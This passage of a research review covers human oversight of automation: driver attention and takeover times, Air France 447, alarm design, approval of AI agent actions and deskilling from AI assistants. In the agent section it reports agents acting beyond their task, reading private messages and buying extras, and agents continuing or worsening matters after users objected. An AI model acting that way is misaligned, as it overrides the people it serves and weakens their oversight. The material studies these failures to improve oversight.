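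*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that adaptive automation, which designers usually think of as help for a busy operator, should also do less when work is quiet, to keep the operator's workload at a suitable level. Too little work can be as dangerous as too much, because attention and awareness decline. For most workplaces, a reasonable first step is a timetable that returns a task to the operator during quiet periods and lets them postpone it when something urgent comes up. This needs no sensors, and a manager can compare how many problems people catch before and after each period of manual work.

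### Attention in partly automated cars

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. This gives ordinary people a job like the plant operator's, and researchers have studied these cars in simulators and on real roads. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between partly automated and manual driving.

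| Measure | Independent samples | Change with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the driving scene | 17 | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side activities, all samples | 10 | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Side activities, in simulators | 3 | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side activities, on roads | 7 | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

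The gaze result is the most secure. Drivers looked less at the road and more elsewhere, including at the instrument panel, and the researchers found no sign of publication bias. The evidence on side activities, such as phone use, is much weaker because it comes mainly from three simulator samples and may overrepresent small studies with large effects. Road studies are also limited, because drivers may behave better with an experimenter in the car.

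On average, then, drivers looked away more even though supervising the car was no less work than driving it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers become bored and look for something else to do. Experience may make drivers less attentive. In one study they reviewed, only drivers who were used to the automation perceived a lower workload, and in another, experienced users did more side activities when it was on. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle, glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of a partly automated drive but not of a manual one. A short test with new users may therefore make a system look safer than it will be after a year of ownership.

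Cameras inside the car can check where the driver is looking and trigger a warning. The American road safety regulator's 2013 guidelines for in-car devices suggest a threshold for that warning. They treat a task as distracting when it takes the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 60 metres in two seconds. A camera can't tell whether a driver who faces forward has understood the traffic ahead, so a test of driver monitoring should also measure whether drivers notice hazards. Otherwise, a system may score well by training drivers to look at the road while they think about something else.

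Letting drivers choose when to use automation may help keep them attentive. In a study by Cooper and colleagues, also in the review, 30 people drove for six to eight weeks. They did fewer side activities when they could choose between manual and partly automated driving than when the researchers told them which to use. This fits the case for adaptable automation, but it is only one study, and people may choose automation on easier roads.

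### Planting test signals

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real weapon. Screening software can insert a picture of one into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener it was a test. Planted signals make targets less rare, give people feedback on their performance, and let managers measure attention directly.

Planted errors are needed to measure how well a reviewer detects errors, because real ones are too rare. If the employer plants one error a week, the reviewer with 50 approvals a day will see 40 planted errors in 200 working days and, on average, one real one. A reviewer who catches 30 of the 40 has an estimated detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. It would take decades to get an equally precise estimate from real errors alone.

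About 40 of every 41 errors that the reviewer meets will then be fake. This does little harm in baggage screening, where the screener should stop the bag whether or not the weapon is real. Faking a failure in a working plant is much more dangerous. Operators who have just taken over already find odd readings hard to interpret, as Bainbridge noted, and they would also have to consider whether a reading was fake. They might hesitate over a real alarm because they suspect a test, or shut down equipment in response to a fake fault. Planted signals suit tasks in which people inspect separate items and the system can intercept their response. Operators should rehearse machine failures in a simulator, or in an exercise that everyone knows about.

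Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, for people who oversee AI agents to catch. Someone who misses a canary could take a break, move to another task or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the practice is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the results to judge performance. People who fear for their jobs will learn to recognise the canaries, which will then lose their value. Employers should therefore vary the canaries, make them resemble real errors and tell staff that they are using them.

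### Approving an AI agent's actions

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with its programming agent, Claude Code, which can ask users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

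Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to argue for replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers were also working on projects that were not their own, and might have been more careful with their own files. But even if the true refusal rate were much higher, individual approval would not be a dependable safeguard.

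Anthropic found that people approved 97% of Claude Code's individual requests in ordinary use but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. People may think harder about a plan than about a single command, or they may disagree with plans more often. The difference is a reason to test whether reviewers find more errors when they make fewer, larger decisions.

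People without a programming background do better but still let many inappropriate actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the job, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. A second saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

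| Method | Average approval requests | Approval rate when asked about actions that went too far |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| AI review first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of actions that went too far and were blocked was 20 percentage points lower with standing rules than with individual approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

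In Yan's study, the group with AI review answered far fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, but did not refuse more of the unwanted actions. This complicates the idea that too many requests are the main problem. However, the session lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much. Nothing real was at stake, and some unwanted actions looked helpful. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport. Participants may have wanted that call even though the task did not include it. Their sense of control was still a poor indicator of how well they were protected, because people in all three groups reported high control.

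People can put effort into checking automation and still miss its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they supervised a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they did not gather the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Telling them specifically which test to run would probably have helped more than reminding them to pay attention.

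Incident reports show what can happen when checking fails, but not how often it fails, because people report the bad cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the command's effect clear. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found undetected errors in 152 of the 695 failures it classified. In one, an agent at the software company Lovable reversed the logic of a login check, so it blocked legitimate users and let others in. More than 170 applications shipped with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

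The same collection also includes failures that had nothing to do with attention. In 42 cases, an agent under fairly close human control did not respond properly when someone tried to intervene. In 25 of those, it carried on or made matters worse after the user had objected. Even an attentive operator therefore needs a stop control that works whatever the agent does.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes these problems worse. The user has to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. This is close to the condition in which the 1993 participants became complacent. The paper also describes a risk that the earlier automation did not have. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training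 could favour confident-sounding agents, whose work would be harder to check. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

The paper recommends limiting approval requests to decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions for review and leaving routine checks to software. For important decisions, users should record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers should provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and avoid asking anyone to approve work they benefit from. Yan's study suggests a risk in the first recommendation, because people who write their own limits may leave most decisions open. An organisation could set firm limits on the worst actions itself and let users decide about the rest.

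Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while a longer plan is already under way. Experience may reduce checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Some of them may have had good reason to trust it by then. Better explanations are another proposed remedy, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust a bad recommendation.

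### Signs that monitoring has become nominal

Monitoring is nominal when the person formally responsible for checking the automation would not notice if it went wrong. Even where the law requires human oversight, a full log of approvals shows only that somebody pressed the button. The first four rows of the table draw on patterns that Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for in the records. Each pattern can have an innocent explanation, so finding one is a reason to investigate before blaming the operator.

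| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has become more skilled | Plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches |
| Complex actions take no longer to review than simple ones | The complex actions are familiar | Ask the reviewer to explain a recent approval |
| The reviewer disagrees with the machine less and less | The machine has improved | Have a second person check a random sample |
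| The reviewer asks for no more information when the stakes rise | The display already shows enough | Check whether the display would reveal a serious error |
| The operator has switched on automatic approval | The permitted actions can do no harm | List the worst action that the setting allows |

An assessor can also compare how long proper checking takes with how much time people have for it. Participants who approved every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each one. At that speed, 50 approvals take less than seven minutes. If a proper check takes two minutes, a reviewer with 50 actions a day needs an hour and 40 minutes. If the manager has set aside only ten minutes, the reviewer can't check every action properly and the monitoring is nominal.

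## Designing alarms, displays and the return to manual control

Even an attentive operator can fail to take over in time. Designers can plan for this by adding up how long a person needs to notice a failure, understand it, decide what to do and act, then comparing the total with the time available. If people need longer than they have, the designer has to shorten one of those steps, give them more time or stop relying on a takeover, because telling them to stay alert will not solve the problem.

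### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

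Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. They responded 1.41 seconds sooner to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though each of those comparisons rests on five or fewer studies.

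Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly a choice, because drivers who aren't rushed check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take over. A short takeover time may therefore indicate an emergency, and designers should not aim for the shortest possible time.

The averages probably underestimate how long a driver would take to respond if the car had not needed help for months. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, and people respond faster with repetition. Nearly all used simulators, and the averages leave out people who never responded.

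### A worked time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, when its sensors detect a stationary vehicle 210 metres ahead. At that speed, the car will hit the vehicle in seven seconds. If the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 75 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within the first 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds.

In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their data, a driver reading from a fixed screen takes an average of 2.15 seconds to respond to a takeover request in an urgent situation. Holding the device multiplies that time by 1.26, and having to allow for other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, which gives about 3.3 seconds. The average driver would stop in time, with a little over a second to spare.

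Slower drivers might not stop in time. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and their standard deviation is 40% of the average, about 15% of drivers would start braking too late to stop. The table compares some ways to reduce that share, all with other traffic present.

| Design | Average time to respond | Time available | Drivers who brake too late |
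|---|---|---|---|
| Audible request, driver reading a phone in the hand | 3.3 s | 4.5 s | 15% |
| Audible request, driver reading a fixed screen | 2.6 s | 4.5 s | 5% |
| Audible and vibrating request, driver reading a fixed screen | 2.2 s | 4.5 s | 2% |
| Audible request, phone in the hand, car brakes gently from the moment of the request | 4.2 s | 10.3 s | 0.6% |

In the last design, the car slows by 2 metres per second every second until the driver brakes harder, which more than doubles the time available to respond. Drivers respond more slowly because the situation is less urgent, but far fewer respond too late. A driver who never responds hits the obstacle at about 28 kilometres an hour instead of 108. Gentle braking is a risk on a busy road because the traffic behind may not expect it.

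These percentages illustrate the method and are not a safety standard. The 40% is an assumption, but it falls between the standard deviations of 28% and 47% of the average in two studies that Zhang and colleagues use to show the range of results. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extremely slow responses, such as when a driver has fallen asleep.

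### Why a quick response is not enough

Takeover time ends when the driver first intervenes, so it doesn't measure whether the driver has seen a lorry in the next lane or understood why the automation stopped. In several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review of 11 studies, which they summarise, concluded that drivers given more time took over more slowly but better, and that less than seven seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver.

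Takeover tests should therefore also measure how well the person understands and handles the situation. Experimenters could freeze a driving simulator a few seconds after the takeover and ask the driver where the other vehicles are and what they are about to do. If most drivers have their hands on the wheel after three seconds but cannot answer until after ten, the designer should allow ten seconds for the takeover.

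### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots took manual control almost immediately but never understood what was wrong. All 228 people on board died. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight using flight recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

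The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure an aircraft's speed through the air. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

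| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the aircraft did | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Started to roll to the right | An autopilot alarm, then false speed readings |
| 5 to 20 seconds | Pitched up and climbed | Two brief stall warnings and a changing list of fault messages |
| 46 seconds | Neared a stall at about 37,500 feet | A continuous stall warning, followed by vibration |
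| About 1 minute | Reached its highest point, about 38,000 feet | Correct readings on all three speed displays |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Fell at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain's return; the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hit the sea | Warnings about the ground in the last 11 seconds |

The pilot flying raised the nose sharply in the first seconds and kept pulling it up for much of the flight. The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but the corrections were too small. Neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain did not identify the stall either.

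BEA simulated the first part of the emergency without the pilot's control movements. The aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its altitude and nose angle would have changed little. The crew therefore needed to do very little at first, and had more time to understand the problem than the alarms suggested. The pilot's control movements used up most of that time within a minute.

### What design explains and what training explains

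The displays made the problem hard to identify. The flight computers had detected that the measured speeds were wrong, but the crew received messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The message screen had seven lines, and its contents changed rapidly as new faults appeared. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have made the crew think they were flying too fast.

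The stall warning competed with other sounds and signals for the crew's attention. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Because the computers had rejected the speed readings, they removed the marks that normally show the stall speed on the display. The crew had a spoken warning and a cricket-like sound, but nothing visual to confirm them. Research cited by the BEA suggests that busy people tend to trust what they see over what they hear when the two conflict, and may not register a rare alarm.

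Meanwhile, the flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When it came back just before the continuous stall warning, it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose slightly. The bars normally appear only when their guidance is valid, so their return gave the pilot a reason to trust them. BEA could not establish that he followed them.

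The stall warning's most serious design fault was that it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle of attack as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. This fault made the stall harder to recognise, but it took effect only later, so it cannot explain how the aircraft got into the stall. BEA considered that it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

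Training also helps explain what happened in the first minute. The co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, where the aircraft has little margin before it stalls. Their stall exercises had been at low altitude, and they had known a stall was coming. They had recently practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but without the many messages they received over the Atlantic. Pilots also learned to associate vibration with flying too fast, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The exercises did not prepare them for the shock of a sudden failure, which needs its own training.

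Other crews' experience helps to separate the two causes. BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable speed and many doubted the stall warning, so this crew was not unusual in being confused. But the known cases had not involved a large departure from the flight path, so a confusing display was not enough to cause a crash. A crew trained to hold a steady attitude and thrust could probably have flown on with the same displays. A clear message that the speeds were unreliable might also have led this crew to the right procedure. No one can know which would have helped more.

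Speed readings can fail in so many ways that BEA thought it impossible to train pilots for every combination of symptoms. It therefore recommended that regulators study a specific warning for this fault. It also recommended that they consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and called for a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds and whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on themselves.

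### Making a growing fault visible

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual movements. For example, suppose a chemical plant's cooling valve is normally 40% open. A pipe is slowly clogging, so the controller opens the valve by another five percentage points every hour to keep the temperature steady. The temperature starts to rise only after 12 hours, when the valve is fully open. A temperature alarm would give the operator little warning, whereas an alarm that sounds when the valve is 60% open would give eight hours' notice.

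The designer has to choose that threshold carefully, because if hot weather regularly opens the valve to 65%, the alarm will sound when nothing is wrong and operators will learn to ignore it. An alarm that compares the valve's position with what is normal for the weather and the production rate would avoid these false alarms, but it is more complicated and may be wrong. A simple graph of the valve's position over the past day also helps, because the operator can see the trend without relying on the calculation.

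To fail visibly, a system must also show what has failed. A loud alarm sounded when the Air France autopilot disconnected, but it did not indicate that the pilots' speed readings were false. Bainbridge adds that people used to computer displays may be in serious trouble if they lose those displays in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and use the computer for the details.

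### Ranking alarms by cause

A single fault can set off dozens of alarms. If a cooling pump stops, the operator may see alarms for low flow, high temperature and high pressure, followed by warnings from every machine that depends on the cooling. Sorting the alarms by cause puts "cooling pump stopped" at the top with its consequences below, whereas sorting them by time or severity can put the pump well down the list.

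To show operators which fault is behind a set of alarms, designers need a map of which faults lead to which alarms. They should test the map with combinations of faults, because a wrong diagnosis at the top of the screen could send everyone to the wrong machine. When the evidence fits more than one cause, the display should show each one and the reading that would tell them apart. Operators also need to be able to open the full list of alarms, in case the map is wrong.

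An audible alarm that reports something the crew already knows should stop or become quieter when a more dangerous condition arises. On the A330, the button that would have silenced the altitude alert was not lit, and one of the crew pressed a lit button beside it, possibly to stop the noise. Designers testing alarms should therefore watch what people do to silence them and check whether they can still hear the alarm for the more dangerous condition.

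### Showing what the automation is doing

A display should show the operator what the automation is controlling, what it will do next and when it will reach its limits. A car's display could show "Steering and speed are automatic. Lane markings end in 20 seconds." That gives the driver time to put down a phone before the request to take over. In the driving experiments, people who could anticipate the request responded about half a second sooner.

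Small mode labels are easy to miss under stress. When the A330's flight director came back, it had changed from holding a constant altitude to commanding a climb. A label on the display indicated the change, but neither pilot called it out. Requiring the crew to switch the flight director back on would have taken a second or two and given them a reason to check what it was set to do. This kind of interruption suits rare changes with serious consequences, because operators who have to confirm every change will soon do so without looking.

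Transparency, which means showing people more of what a machine perceives, intends and is unsure about, does not always improve takeovers, though many designers hope it will. Zhang and colleagues pooled experiments and found that takeover requests indicating where the hazard was had almost no effect on average takeover time. Lights at the edge of the driver's view that showed the state of the automation or the road also made little difference. Both may still help drivers choose a better manoeuvre, which takeover time does not measure.

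Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the overall results worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's advice added to their work. Wrong information can also mislead people, as it did the airline pilots whose aid gave false reports of where ice was forming. Designers should therefore test each addition to a display under time pressure, with correct and incorrect information, and remove it if people do no better with it.

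Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when a faster method exists. This makes sense when the operator's check prevents enough errors to justify the lost speed. Otherwise, it is better to have the operator check something simpler, such as whether the result is within safe limits.

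### Handing over in stages

Automation can return a task to a person in stages. A car could give an early warning, wait for the driver to look at the road, then return the steering while still controlling the speed. A plant could hold its temperatures steady while the operator diagnoses a fault, then hand over one control at a time. This gives the person time to rebuild their awareness and learn how the system is responding before they control all of it.

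A staged handover can leave people unsure who is in charge. About a minute and a half into the Air France emergency, the second pilot took control without the standard announcement, and the first took it back almost immediately. Later, both moved their control sticks at the same time. On the A330, one pilot cannot easily see the other's stick movements. A person sharing control with a machine could have similar trouble, so the display should show whether the person or the machine has each control, and the machine should keep doing a task until the person has clearly accepted it.

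Designers also need to decide what happens if nobody takes back control. The automation could slow the car, stop it in its lane and switch on the hazard lights, or try to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so the car may need to start moving to a safer place while enough of its sensors still work to get it there.

### When people cannot be fast enough

Bainbridge argued that shutdown should be automatic when it is simple and cheap. Otherwise, the choice between manual and automatic shutdown depends on how fast the process changes. Operators can shut down a process themselves if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. For failures in between, thoroughly practised manual actions may give operators more time. If a person cannot complete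 all the actions, the machine should do some of them.

A system that cannot stop may still have a stable state to fall back on. The A330's procedure for unreliable speed gives pilots a nose angle and thrust setting that keep the aircraft level without a speed reading. Designers could explore having the automation hold those settings for a short time while it alerts the crew to what has failed. They would have to show that this is safe near the ground and when other instruments have failed.

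Some systems cannot be stopped safely and do not stay stable long enough for a person to respond. Bainbridge advised against building such a system if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

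## Designing AI assistants that leave people able to work alone

A driver who takes over from an automated car already knows how to drive, but a programmer who has to repair code that an AI assistant wrote may never have learned how that kind of code works. Alarms and extra time won't make up for that. Designers of AI assistants therefore need to consider unaided performance, or how well a person does the task once the AI is gone. Researchers have measured it in several experiments, and the results depend heavily on what people ask the assistant to do.

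### How a correct answer removes practice

Cognitive offloading means handing part of one's thinking to an external aid, such as a calendar or a calculator. It is often sensible because it frees attention for something else, but it does harm when people hand over the part of a task they need to practise. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) calls a request for the complete solution "answer offloading".

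To work out 5/6 − 1/3, a student must notice that the fractions need a common denominator, turn 1/3 into 2/6, subtract to get 3/6 and simplify that to 1/2. A student who asks an AI assistant "How do I start?" still has three of these steps to do, while one who asks "What is the answer?" has none. Both submit 1/2, so a teacher who sees only the answers cannot tell who has practised. People generally do better later if they have produced an answer themselves than if they have read a clear worked solution.

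Users have little reason to notice the loss. A fluent explanation is easy to follow, and people can mistake following a method for being able to choose and apply it. Their results also improve while they have the assistant. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse afterwards, and their scores with the AI overestimated how well they would do without it. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. However, the experimenters set the cost of each request, and people made more requests when that cost was lower.

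Students who learn less because they used a chatbot may not realise it, even after taking an exam. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that high-school students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam that followed than students who had practised without one. The students who had used the chatbot did not believe that they had done worse or learned less.

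### Experiments that took the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". The other participants had no AI. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

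| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

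The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI probably lost more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short pretest without AI to decide whom to keep. The gap between the groups was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

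Part of the remaining gap could come from annoyance at losing the tool. In the second and third experiments, people without AI also lost a sidebar before the final problems, but it had held only worked examples or general tips. Losing those is less disappointing than losing a tool that was doing the work. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping problems, whereas an employee can rarely leave a task undone and still be paid.

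In the second experiment, participants with access to the AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and did worse than in the pretest. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The first group also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for the second.

This pattern suggests that asking for answers causes the harm, but the comparison does not prove it, because people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI at all. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the people without access, who had also worked alone throughout. People who ignore an available assistant are evidently more able or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy pretest questions showed no significant difference. The same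 may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who ask only for hints.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more readily. An assistant that finishes a task in seconds may make ordinary effort feel slow. People who never struggle through a problem also have no chance to find out that they can solve it. The experiments did not test either explanation.

### Software developers learning a new tool

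Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 regular Python programmers, most of them professional or freelance developers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI did. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that people without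 AI ran into and had to fix themselves.

They watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
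| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, close to the score of developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people were not assigned to them. Those who kept asking the assistant to find faults were the slowest and scored the lowest, perhaps because they were already struggling. The 86% comes from two people, too few to justify a training policy. Still, the comparison suggests that an assistant can write code without preventing its user from learning, if the user then makes an effort to understand what it wrote.

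People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes (about 13%) longer than those who delegated everything. A manager may find the extra time worthwhile for someone who will have to maintain the code. Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents could reduce learning further, because composing a question makes people think about the task and agents require fewer questions.

In the researchers' first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check whether people were using AI. An employer who wants to measure unaided performance will probably need to supervise the test.

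### Hints in place of answers

An assistant can give hints instead of solutions. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a tutor built on the same model. They gave the tutor the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but not the answer.

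| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences in students' earlier grades. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 5 percentage points. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores essentially unchanged, so it prevented the harm but did not improve what students could do alone. Students who used the tutor still thought they had done significantly better in the exam. A training manager who relied on practice scores or learners' opinions would have judged it a great success.

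The ordinary chatbot also gave correct answers only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by teaching them mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem with a similar practice problem. Students did not lose significantly more marks on exam problems when the chatbot had made more logical errors on the matching practice problems, though there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors had an effect. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch. The tutor both withheld answers and used teachers' notes, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to its advantage.

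To prepare those notes, teachers had to write a solution and a list of likely mistakes for each of 57 practice problems. That is feasible for a course that many people take, but not for office work in which every task is new and nobody has the solution yet.

Learners can also get around a hint system. Some click through the hints until the last one reveals the answer, which researchers call gaming the system. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly linked this habit with poorer learning. Others can ask a different chatbot for the answer. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff were present to prevent this, but most workplaces have no such supervision. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners and make them more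 dependent on the system.

Hints can also improve learning compared with no help at all. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received ChatGPT's mathematics hints had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Learning gains from human tutors' hints did not differ significantly from those from ChatGPT's. This was a less demanding comparison than the one in Turkey, where students without AI still had a textbook and notes.

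Users may welcome this kind of restraint. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that steers people towards help with the part of a problem they are stuck on. One participant valued it as a middle ground between staying stuck and giving up the chance to learn. But its users' ratings of how well they managed their own learning changed no more than those of people using the comparison tool, so this praise does not show that the tool taught people to work without it.

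### Feedback on what people hand over

Maier and colleagues tried to change what people asked an AI assistant for without limiting what it would do. They had 704 adults in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test alone. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that gave guidance at first and supplied the full answer only if they explicitly asked.

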